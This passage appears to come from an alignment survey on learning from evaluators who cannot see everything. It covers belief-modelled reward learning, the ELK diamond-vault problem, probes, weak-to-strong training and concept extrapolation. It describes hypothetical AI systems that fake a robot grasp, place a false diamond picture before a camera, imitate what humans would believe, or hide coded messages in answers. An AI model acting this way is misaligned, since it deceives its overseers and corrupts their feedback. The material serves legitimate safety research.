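An error of ten percentage points in one direction makes the learner slightly reward the deception, while the same error in the other direction doubles the apparent reward for grasping. The two kinds of clip look so similar to the evaluators that a single point of feedback has to separate the two rewards. In practice, a designer would therefore want feedback on cases that people see as clearly different, which is a stronger requirement than the formal condition for removing ambiguity.

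### Using the system's features instead of the person's

So far we have assumed that the learner knows which features the evaluators use. Usually nobody could list those features, and the system may divide the situation up differently. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a learner can safely use a different belief model with its own features.

They require the substitute to "cover" the person's model. This means that for any rewards the person might have, some rewards on the substitute's features give every trajectory the same value and the same feedback. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity, the learner can fit rewards to the feedback without referring to the person's features. Some rewards on the substitute's features will match the person's real preferences and fit the feedback, and any other rewards that fit must assign the same values because there is no ambiguity.

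One way to guarantee covering is a linear ontology translation, a matrix $M$ that turns the system's feature strengths into the person's. If the system describes a trajectory by the true strengths $\hat{t}$ and the believed strengths $\hat{b}$, the same matrix must translate both:

$$t = M\hat{t} \qquad\qquad b = M\hat{b}$$

Suppose the robot has no feature for "grasped". It has "pressure on the left finger", "pressure on the right finger" and "ball hidden from the camera". A real grasp is (1, 1, 1) and a faked one is (0, 0, 1), but evaluators believe that both are (1, 1, 1). If "grasped" is the average of the two pressures, the translation of the faked grasp is

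$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is the person's own description of it. The person's rewards also carry over, because $t \cdot r = (M\hat{t}) \cdot r = \hat{t} \cdot (M^{\top} r)$, where $M^{\top}$ is the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. The rewards (5, 0) become (2.5, 2.5, 0), half for each finger's pressure, which gives a real grasp 5 and a faked one 0. The same step works for the feedback, with $\hat{b}$ in place of $\hat{t}$.

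De Blanc's method has to find its map between models. Here, the learner fits the three rewards directly to people's feedback, so the matrix $M$ has to exist but nobody needs to know it.

However, more features create more ambiguity. In the two-feature model, the evaluators' beliefs left one quantity undetermined, namely how to split 5 points between two rewards. With three features, they leave two undetermined. A designer who adds features to make sure they cover the person's concepts will therefore need feedback on a wider variety of cases.

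### Building the belief model from a foundation model

Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Such a network has a great many internal features, and because it is trained on human writing, human concepts are plausibly among them or are simple combinations of them. The proposal has four steps.

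1. Give the network full information about a trajectory and record its internal features. These serve as the true strengths, $\hat{t}$.
2. Adapt the network so that its internal features reflect what an evaluator would believe about the trajectory. These serve as the believed strengths, $\hat{b}$.
3. Find the rewards on the believed strengths that best predict the evaluators' feedback.
4. Apply those rewards to the true strengths, and train the AI system on the result.

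An ordinary reward model, which predicts human ratings in RLHF, has no equivalent of the second step. If its input includes information the evaluators lacked, it can learn to reward whatever fooled them, as the learner that arrived at (0, 5) did. It can't distinguish a real grasp from a faked one if its input is limited to what they saw.

The first step requires a network that is harder to fool than the evaluators. If its features also represent the faked grasp as a real one, the fourth step will reward the fake. The method uses the network's knowledge without asking it any questions, unlike attempts to train a system to report hidden facts truthfully.

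### Concepts that do not add up

One objection is that designers can't confirm that a translation into features exists if they can't list those features. They could test concepts they can name by checking whether a weighted sum of the network's features predicts people's labels, but success with "grasped" is limited evidence about "consent". The labels may also reflect someone else's concepts. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand an explanation that a patient couldn't follow. They add that labels from existing collections can miss an expert's concepts, or use a familiar word in a sense the expert would reject. Since even common nouns have many variants of meaning, a model that pools feedback from hundreds of evaluators may need a different matrix for each group.

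A linear translation can also fail. If it averages the pressures from the two fingers, a ball pressed by one finger counts as half grasped and earns 2.5 points, though people would probably say that the robot had not grasped it at all. Changing the weights doesn't help, because if pressure from either finger alone must count as 0, both weights must be 0, and then pressure from both fingers also counts as 0. A linear translation works again if the system has a separate feature for "both fingers press the ball". Large networks have many features for combinations, so this problem may be less common in them than in a small model, but nobody knows which combinations human concepts require.

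Rewards can also fail to add up. An operation may be valuable if the patient consents and a serious wrong if the patient doesn't. Adding separate rewards for "operation" and "consent" can capture this difference only by making consent just as valuable when no operation takes place. The person's model needs a combined feature such as "operation without consent", and the system's features must be able to express it.

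Evaluators also make mistakes that do not come from a poor view. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when they check the work of a more capable AI model. A belief model that assumed evaluators drew careful conclusions from the video would misread feedback from someone who had already decided what to expect.

### Evidence on the separate steps

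Nobody appears to have tested the whole proposal, and Lang and Forré call it preliminary in the journal version. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) support its starting point, that beliefs shape feedback. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, they found that people's beliefs about what an agent can do affect which behaviour they prefer. For instance, someone might approve of a robot's short cut down a staircase only if they think it can manage stairs. Such beliefs differ from mistaken beliefs about what the robot has just done, so a full model of feedback would probably need to include both.

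Evidence on whether networks can represent an evaluator's beliefs is mixed and partly out of date. In 2024, *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* asked GPT-4 to predict how people would answer questions about a scene they could only partly see. Both GPT-4 and a set of hand-written rules were right only about 50–75% of the time. More recently, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested 41 language models with downloadable weights on the false belief task, in which a character may not know that somebody has moved an object. Of these models, 34% were sensitive to what the character knew. Larger models were more sensitive, so today's strongest systems would probably do better than either result suggests. However, the second step is harder than predicting what someone will say, because it requires internal features that match the person's beliefs closely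 enough for the same rewards to apply to both.

Correcting people's mistaken beliefs before they give feedback avoids the need to model those beliefs. *RLHS* (2025) addresses cases where users rate advice highly because they don't foresee what will happen if they follow it. It simulates the consequences and then collects the feedback. A side camera likewise corrects what people believe about the robot hand. Correcting beliefs is probably better than modeling them wherever possible, because it doesn't require a precise estimate of what people wrongly believed. It works less well when people couldn't understand the fuller picture, either because it is too complicated or because it uses concepts they lack. When the robot instead lacks a feature that people care about, they may be able to teach it that feature directly.

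A small test of Lang and Forré's method would be fairly easy to design. Evaluators could rate clips from a badly placed camera. Researchers could then infer rewards from those ratings, with and without a belief model, and compare the results with ratings from people who saw every angle. This test would be much harder to repeat for the tasks that motivate the method, where no person has the full view. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier methods that model evaluators' beliefs, including one that Lang helped to develop. These earlier methods depend on knowing the correct answer for each task or on measuring what evaluators believe, which limits their use in open-ended interactions.

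## Getting answers in human terms about facts people cannot check

Evaluators who cannot see what a system did can try asking it. A network that predicts events well may represent facts that its users cannot check. Christiano and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), call the problem of getting it to report those facts "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. This is a problem of specifying a generalization, because designers can train the network only on questions whose answers they know but need it to generalize correctly to questions they can't answer. Mistakes on those questions are also the hardest to notice.

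### The vault and the camera

In the main ELK example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would rate highly. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. The search could therefore settle on one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real diamond, since the video would look just as good. Extra cameras help only until the search finds actions that fool all of them.

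The predictor may still represent the theft, so the designers attach a reporter to answer questions about it. They train the reporter on cases that people fully understand, such as those where a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will keep answering correctly when a stronger system runs the vault.

### Why two reporters score the same

We can use two models of the world to describe the difficulty. Let $\omega$ be everything people can see, which is the video and the list of actions. A person's model has a set $S$ of possible histories, a probability $P$ for each, and a rule $O$ for what people would see if that history happened. The predictor's model has its own $S'$, $P'$ and $O'$. Both models cover the same observations $\omega$, but their histories can be very different. The person's may involve diamonds and thieves, while the predictor's may list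 what is at each point in space.

A person who sees $\omega$ works out which histories could have produced it, and answers a question $q$ on that basis:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big)$$

The intended answer uses the predictor's better account of what happened. It needs a map $c$ from $S'$ to $S$, much like de Blanc's map from an agent's new model to its old one:

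$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid O'(s') = \omega))\big)$$

A direct translator computes the intended answer, and a human simulator computes the answer a human would give. The table shows how each would answer when asked whether the diamond is in the vault.

| What the predictor represents | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
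| Diamond in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Diamond stolen behind a clumsy fake picture | Picture with visible edges | No | No |
| Diamond stolen behind a perfect fake picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first three kinds of case. The two reporters give the same answers in all of these, so they score the same in training. A mislabelled case of the fourth kind would favour the human simulator. With perfect labels, the choice between the reporters depends on the network's inductive bias. That bias could also favour the human simulator, which needs a model of how people reason but not the map $c$.

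### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test proposals in a game between a "builder", who suggests a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a possible situation in which it would fail. They want a method that works whatever the network learns, so a single coherent counterexample, even an unlikely one, defeats a proposal. A counterexample therefore shows that a method is not guaranteed to work, which is much weaker than showing that it would fail in practice.

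One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits one that the observers don't think of. A reporter that imitates the observers will give the wrong answer, but one that checks for all 100 weaknesses will give the right answer while still reasoning entirely in human terms. That reporter would miss an attack based on physics that nobody has discovered.

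The designers could respond by using AI assistants to speed up science, so that people's concepts catch up with the system's. But training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science. For instance, a system that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. Unless the designers had the resources to train the second kind, they would still lack some of the concepts that the vault's system uses.

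### Imitative generalization

A method called imitative generalization searches directly for the ideas people are missing. These take the form of readable hypotheses, such as a page of text, that a person could add to what they already believe. People judge how plausible some of the hypotheses are and what each one predicts, and a network learns to imitate their judgements. The method then searches for a plausible hypothesis that predicts the data well, and the system applies it to new cases as a person would.

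The image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to snow had training pictures that could fit two rules equally well, "wolves have long muzzles and narrow chests" and "wolves are the animals standing on snow." People would find the snow rule absurd, so the method would select the muzzle rule, and the system could apply it to a million pictures that nobody has time to check. People supply their knowledge of wolves by judging the rules, and that knowledge can settle cases that no labelled picture covers.

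The method works only if people can read and use the best hypothesis. In the vault, the designers would like to learn about transistors from the hypothesis while keeping their concepts of "diamond" and "thief". But the most accurate model might not contain those concepts. It could predict the video from millions of unnamed quantities, and a person who adopted it could then predict the video but not tell whether the diamond was there. A simpler hypothesis that people could read might leave out the knowledge that the system uses to tamper with the camera.

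Christiano and colleagues worry most about models like this, whose workings don't match any concept a person would recognize. They compare the designers to people who receive the code for a simulation of our universe from aliens. These people could watch the code run and look for the part that represents a diamond, and the right match might seem obvious once they found it. But they have no general account of how to recognize the right match in whatever model they receive. If they search for it by training on questions they can already answer, they may find another human simulator instead.

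### Penalizing the human simulator

Other proposals keep the same labels and penalize some feature of the reporter. Penalizing complexity might help, because a human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Suppose the human model takes 10 million bits to describe and covers 10,000 concepts. The direct translator is simpler as long as its definitions average less than 1,000 bits. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, a definition of "diamond" may be much longer than that, while the human simulator stays the same size. Training a reporter for a single concept would raise the limit to 10 million bits, but the definition could still exceed that if the predictor is large enough.

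Penalizing computation is more promising. A human simulator has to compute what a person would infer from the video to answer even one question, whereas a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The penalty fails if the predictor is so large that finding the relevant facts in it takes more computation than imitating human reasoning about the training questions. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether designers could prevent this by choosing questions that make imitation require enough computation.

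Designers could also use the order of the predictor's calculations. If it calculates where the diamond is before it calculates what the camera will show, they could penalize reporters that wait for the later steps. This can fail if a thief rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can calculate what people will believe but not yet what will happen to the diamond. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict either one will say the diamond is safe.

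The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for new ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* sorts most of the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. Many people proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But answers can vary without tracking the truth. If people who saw a certain video would think there was a 5% chance of theft, a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and report a theft in 5% of such cases, whether or not one had happened.

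The table gives five more proposals from the ELK report and the prize contest.

| Proposal | Why it might favour a direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize reporters that work with many predictors | A direct translator relies on one predictor's internal details, but a human simulator needs only the predicted video | A human simulator that checks for the intended predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other |
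| Penalize inconsistent answers | A human simulator may report tampering in one case and deny it in a nearly identical one | A reporter that works out which sets of answers people would find consistent |
| Reward answers that help another AI system reconstruct the predictor's state | True answers carry information about that state | A reporter that hides a code in answers nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon |
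| Require small changes in the predictor's state to have small effects on answers | As a thief puts up a fake screen faster and faster, a human simulator's answer flips when the camera can no longer catch it | A predictor that stores sentences, in which adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | The compressed version could leave out what people will believe | A compressor that works out what people will believe and stores only that |

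Some of these counterexamples need more pessimistic assumptions than others. To win a full prize from the Alignment Research Center, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples the center had already published. It could still win if the center could construct a new counterexample that seemed less likely to arise. If a designer combined several penalties, only a network that met several pessimistic assumptions at once would defeat them. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at perhaps 50%.

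### Questions with clear answers

In ELK, Christiano and colleagues want a reporter to correctly answer questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what had happened. This is a narrower aim than translating everything a system represents. Suppose someone asks, "Is this the chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" and the predictor represents only constantly changing fields, in which no object persists. The reporter should still answer yes if nobody touched the chair, and no if somebody secretly swapped it for an identical one. If somebody replaced it piece by piece, whether it is the same chair may be unclear, but answering that nothing had happened to it would clearly be wrong.

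The reporter can sometimes give a useful answer even when the human concept is mistaken. People who think miasma, or bad air, causes flu might ask whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. If the guests caught a virus, "yes" is a reasonable answer, because something real produced the pattern they call miasma. If a poisoner chose those ten guests from the invitation list, the answer should be no. The boundaries are blurry, so Christiano and colleagues would not count a reporter's mistake about miasma as a clear failure.

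They think answering only the clear questions may be enough to use powerful AI systems safely. If such systems keep people safe and free to think, people can leave harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. An outcome in which it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy is already worth avoiding, so the reporter wouldn't need to classify it correctly.

Translating into human terms may discard information that matters. Suppose tiny machines in a person's brain influence seemingly random choices, such as which number between 1 and 10 the person picks. The narrow aim allows the reporter to attribute the choice to chance, since the person has no concept of the machines. A possible defence is that things people can't describe do harm only through effects they can describe. For example, if thousands of seemingly random choices all made the person slightly more likely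 to favour one company, people could understand that pattern without knowing how the machines worked. This defence is less convincing when the machines slowly change what the person values, since the person might approve of each step. Christiano and colleagues recognize this problem and treat it separately from ELK.

### If one more answer is always safe

The proposals so far would find the translation automatically, using only cases that people can label. Some alignment researchers doubt that such "automated ontology identification" could ever be guaranteed to work. Their argument concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a set $E_0$ of easy cases that people can answer perfectly. They suppose that an algorithm can always use the easy cases to find a reporter with two properties:

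- It is cautious, which means that it never says yes when the right answer is no. It may say no when the right answer is yes.
- It is helpful, which means that it says yes to at least one case outside the easy set.

Since every yes from a cautious reporter is correct, the designers can add its new answers to the easy set and run the algorithm again, perhaps with a new predictor. This gives a growing series of sets, $E_0 \subset E_1 \subset E_2 \subset \dots$. If there are finitely many cases, the process can stop only when the reporters together have said yes to every case where yes is right. A limited set of ordinary labels would then have determined the answers in all other cases, including strange ones.

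It is hard to see how a reporter could learn which changes matter to people from labels that cover only plain facts. Suppose an operation turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to its molecules. All its organs would work, but it would starve because its body could not use ordinary food. A cautious reporter should not answer that this dog is healthy. Yet mirroring a diamond, or merely turning a dog around, would not matter to the owner. To tell these cases apart, the reporter apparently needs information about what people want from dogs and diamonds.

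One reply is that the question doesn't need an answer in every case. A reporter could answer "unclear" about a diamond that somebody had taken apart atom by atom and rebuilt, and the system could choose plans that avoid such cases. Repetition would then answer only the clear questions, which is all that ELK requires. Defenders of the argument respond that the reporter must still determine which cases are unclear, and that this also depends on what people value. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not think to list the dog as an unclear case.

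Another reply is that the information enters through the assumptions. Assuming that a cautious and helpful reporter exists for every easy set means assuming that something in the predictors already matches the human boundary. This assumption becomes stronger as the range of cases grows, so its strong consequences aren't surprising. If there are infinitely many cases, the process might also never reach most of them. For example, if the first round covered another 10% of cases, the next 5% and the next 2.5%, with each gain half the previous one, the total gain would never exceed 20%. Those who proposed the argument acknowledge that they haven't shown that the process reaches every case, or that reaching every case would be contradictory.

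A predictor could also learn about human concepts from its own training data. A network that predicts what people say about dogs will probably have learned a lot about what people want from dogs. But the reporter must use this knowledge to work out what people mean by "healthy", and not only what they would say after examining the dog. This is again the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. The argument is therefore most convincing against an algorithm meant to guarantee correct answers from labels alone. It does not rule out reporters that are usually right, or people finding the translation themselves by studying a network piece by piece.

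### Training on easy questions

A network may generalize well even without a guarantee that it will, so finding out how a reporter is likely to behave partly requires experiments. The original plan for the vault relied on easy-to-hard generalization, in which a network trained on easy questions also gets better at hard ones. Earlier studies disagreed about how well this works, and some found easy training questions almost as useful as hard ones.

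Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker generalization. They measured difficulty from the answers that thousands of language models had given to six sets of test questions. In their statistical model, a language model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

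The probability is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal, and 73% when ability is one unit higher. They divided each set of questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and some models did worse than before training. The pattern was similar for all seven models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters, although some Qwen models generalized moderately well on school maths problems.

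Kordi and colleagues also found that questions that are hard for people are often not hard for language models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between difficulty for models and the length of the answer in one set of maths problems, and most of the others were close to zero. This matters for ELK, where "easy" means easy for people to check. Some facts that people can't check may be easy for the predictor, which would give a reporter a better chance than these results suggest. The experiments also measured whether models could solve harder problems, so a failure may reflect a lack of ability, whereas a reporter in the vault has to pass on something that the predictor already represents.

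### Reading internal states

Experiments with "probes" come closer to this situation. A probe is a simple formula that estimates something, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's internal state. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes tests on models that answer truthfully when the prompt mentions Alice but give false answers to hard questions when it mentions Bob. Probes trained only on easy questions in prompts that mentioned Alice could still recover much of the truth on hard questions in prompts that mentioned Bob. This is encouraging, because a probe that only copied the model's answers would have failed. But the researchers already knew the correct answers and could check the results.

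Researchers have also tried to find the truth in a network without using any labels. A method called contrast-consistent search gives a probe a statement with "yes" added and the same statement with "no" added. If the probe assigns these the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimizes

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency, and the second penalizes uncertainty. A probe that gives a true statement 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" has a loss of 0.01. But if each prompt also mentions whether a character agrees with the statement, a probe that gives 0.9 to the answer matching the character's opinion and 0.1 to the other has the same loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor the probe that tracks truth.

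*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this and several similar methods, together with probes trained on easy questions, under more realistic conditions. Adding a character's opinion to maths problems lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation or tense of an answer had less effect, probably because models give those features less weight. Nearly every method sorted politicians' statements more by political leaning than by accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

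The methods also struggled to detect rare dangers. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after seeing examples, at least 99% of which were safe. They measured how often a method would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. Only one method scored above 0.75, a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Most methods' confidence was also about as high on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on maths. Combining methods helped only in some cases. In real use, nobody would have the correct answers needed to notice such failures.

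A method without labels also can't find a concept that doesn't stand out to the network. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The researchers asked a model only to judge which of two poems was better, and their method did no better than guessing because the model had no information about the reader's taste. The same limit could apply to human concepts that play little part in how a system predicts the world.

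### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization addresses the case in which labels exist but contain mistakes. In experiments, a small model plays the part of the human supervisor and labels examples for a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced this test and found that the larger model could avoid some of its teacher's mistakes. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

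$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 75% after training on the teacher's labels and 80% after training on correct labels, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

The best results so far come from methods that AI systems developed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, first had two people spend seven days improving four existing methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 for maths and 0.47 for code. The second-best method worked for maths but made the results for code worse.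 When Wen and colleagues tried one of the more successful methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the half-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Several of these methods rely on the student's own internal categories. One that reached 0.93 used contrast-consistent search to find a likely "truth" direction in the student's internal states, and gave more weight to examples on which that direction agreed with the teacher. This works when the student's most prominent categories match the intended ones, which is likely when both models learned from similar human writing. The AI researchers could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see each one's PGR, which the scoring program computed from the correct answers. People who supervise a system on questions they can't answer would have no such score.

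A weak supervisor's mistakes can also follow a pattern that is easy for the student to learn. If people consistently reward answers that agree with them, a student that learns to agree will fit the labels better than one that learns to answer correctly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes weak-to-strong training mathematically and traces its main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It also warns against training for so long that the student copies the supervisor's errors.

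In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) deal with such patterns by telling the student what is wrong with the feedback. In one experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, then asked it for "unbiased" answers, a label it had not seen in training. The model was even-handed on 64.8% of the test questions, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same answers without labels. The score before the slanted training was 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

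In a second experiment, a model checked simple sums for a simulated evaluator who often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt included a label stating how suggestible the evaluator was. When Harris and colleagues asked for answers suited to an evaluator less suggestible than any in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% without labels. Three of the nine training runs did not show this improvement.

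This approach depends on the model already having a suitable concept of an unbiased or careful evaluator. For the vault, the designers might ask for the answers that an evaluator who knows everything that happened would give. A direct translator would give those answers, but a network could instead have learned that such an evaluator is someone who sounds certain about what the camera shows.

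## Extending a concept to cases it was never defined for

Even a perfect translator can only report what a human concept implies, and many concepts imply nothing definite about cases that nobody had in mind. People could once define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain went together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical police AI system trained on that definition today. It would arrest heart transplant surgeons, because their patients' hearts stop during surgery. Doctors now generally define death by the state of the brain, and they would have to revise the definition again if a technology could rebuild brains.

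Franklin and colleagues, including Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI, call this breakdown model splintering. Features that used to occur together stop doing so, and a concept that relied on their correlation no longer applies clearly. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new setting while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept defines a goal, a reward or a preference, they use the terms value splintering and value extrapolation. The change in what "death" means is model splintering for anyone who uses the word, and also value splintering for a system whose goal is to prevent deaths.

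In Armstrong's formal version, a goal splinters if it has no simple restatement in the new model, or if it has several that agree on the old cases but disagree on new ones. De Blanc's map between models would pick one restatement automatically, whereas a test for splintering would show that more than one was possible.

### One successor or several

When relativity replaced Newton's theory of motion, it split the concept of mass. In Newton's theory, an object's mass measures how strongly it resists a push in any direction, and it also equals the object's momentum divided by its velocity. Relativity gives these descriptions different values for a moving object, which depend on the factor $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$, where $v$ is the object's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. The table shows the values for an object with a mass of 1 kg at rest.

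| Newtonian description of mass | Value in relativity | At 60% of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to a push along the direction of motion | $\gamma^3 m$ | 1.95 kg |
| Resistance to a sideways push | $\gamma m$ | 1.25 kg |
| Momentum divided by velocity | $\gamma m$ | 1.25 kg |
| Resistance to a push when at rest | $m$ | 1 kg |

For a passenger jet, the four values differ by about one part in a trillion, so no measurement in Newton's time could have distinguished them. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Armstrong says that energy and inertial mass had only one real successor, but adds that physicists may have discarded others along the way. They did so with mass, since early writers on relativity called the first two rows "longitudinal" and "transverse" mass, while physicists today usually use "mass" for the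 last row. Armstrong thinks temperature has two successors still in use. One is the physicist's quantity, defined by how energy changes with entropy, and the other is how hot something feels.

Moral concepts can splinter in the same way. Armstrong thinks that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is relatively clear, and that some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the line is less clear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, people would have had to decide which rights applied to beings who might not value everything those rights protect. Armstrong suggests that people could draw the boundary widely or avoid creating beings that would blur it.

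### Refusing to extend the concept

A system that meets an undefined case can decline to apply the concept to it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) propose "conservative concepts" for this purpose in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their example, a system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and must then make more screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two sets might admit extremely tiny screwdrivers, which could be cheaper to make. The narrowest rule would admit only the original 10,000, which the system could not copy exactly. A conservative concept would be narrower than the first rule and broader than the second, so the system would make fairly ordinary screwdrivers.

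Training a system to find this middle ground is hard. If the system searches for whatever its classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver, it may find a strange object unlike anything in the training set. Taylor and colleagues also leave open whether "conservative" names a single natural property of concepts.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* adds that an ordinary result can be produced in a bad way. A system told to produce smiles might make tiny molecular smiley faces. If it were limited to normal smiles with normal causes, it might still give everyone heroin. Arbital considers this closer to the intended goal and treats conservatism as one component of a safe design.

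Whether a narrow concept is cautious also depends on how it is used. A narrow concept of "screwdriver" is cautious because it keeps the system from making odd ones. But in a rule against harming people, a narrow concept of "person" would leave Neanderthals unprotected, so a wide concept is more cautious. In the transplant case, the police system still has to decide whether to make an arrest, even if it refuses to classify the patient.

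### Asking when the candidates disagree

A second policy is for the system to detect when the training data allow several answers and ask a person which is right. Taylor and colleagues call this "inductive ambiguity identification". They illustrate it with an old parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all the pictures of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to classify the tanks by brightness. A better system would detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about one.

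One way to do this is "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it outputs the symbol $\bot$, and a person supplies the label. Suppose there are $N$ definite rules and one of them is right. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most $N - 1$ questions and never gives a wrong answer.

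This guarantee depends on a short list of rules. With three features that always agreed in training, 64 rules fit the data. A learner that kept them all would have to ask about each of the six unseen combinations, which is no better than labelling everything. Excluding most rules in advance saves questions but risks excluding the right one. Taylor and colleagues say that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the methods' guarantees require one hypothesis to be correct. A variant that relaxes this requirement may need exponentially more labels as the number of dimensions grows.

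People must also be able to understand the question. A person can look at a picture of a tank and say what it is, but there may be no picture or human word for a concept inside an advanced system. The system could work out how to phrase the question, but the check would then depend on the system's honesty.

### Training predictors to disagree

Large neural networks can't be used to list every rule that fits their data, but they can be trained to learn a few contrasting ones. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a method for this called DivDis. In one of the paper's motivating examples, many patients whose chest X-rays show a collapsed lung already have a thin drain that treats it. A classifier trained on these X-rays can learn to detect the drain and then miss untreated patients.

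Their running example has labelled photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The learner also receives unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use it, including cows on sand and camels on grass. DivDis trains one network with several "heads", each of which gives its own answer. Every head must label the original photographs correctly, but the heads must give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled ones. For heads $f_1, f_2, \dots$, training minimizes

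$$\sum_i E(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i B(f_i)$$

Here $E$ penalizes mistakes on the labelled photographs, and $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled ones. $B$ stops a head from giving every unlabelled photograph the same answer, by comparing its proportion of "cow" answers with an expected proportion. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each penalty.

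Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of all four combinations. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, both predict "cow" on a quarter of the photographs, as expected if their predictions were independent ($0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$), so their mutual information is zero. If both heads classify by the background, their mutual information is one bit. It is also one bit if one head always predicts the opposite of the other, because both still use the same feature. This is why DivDis penalizes dependence rather than rewarding disagreement alone.

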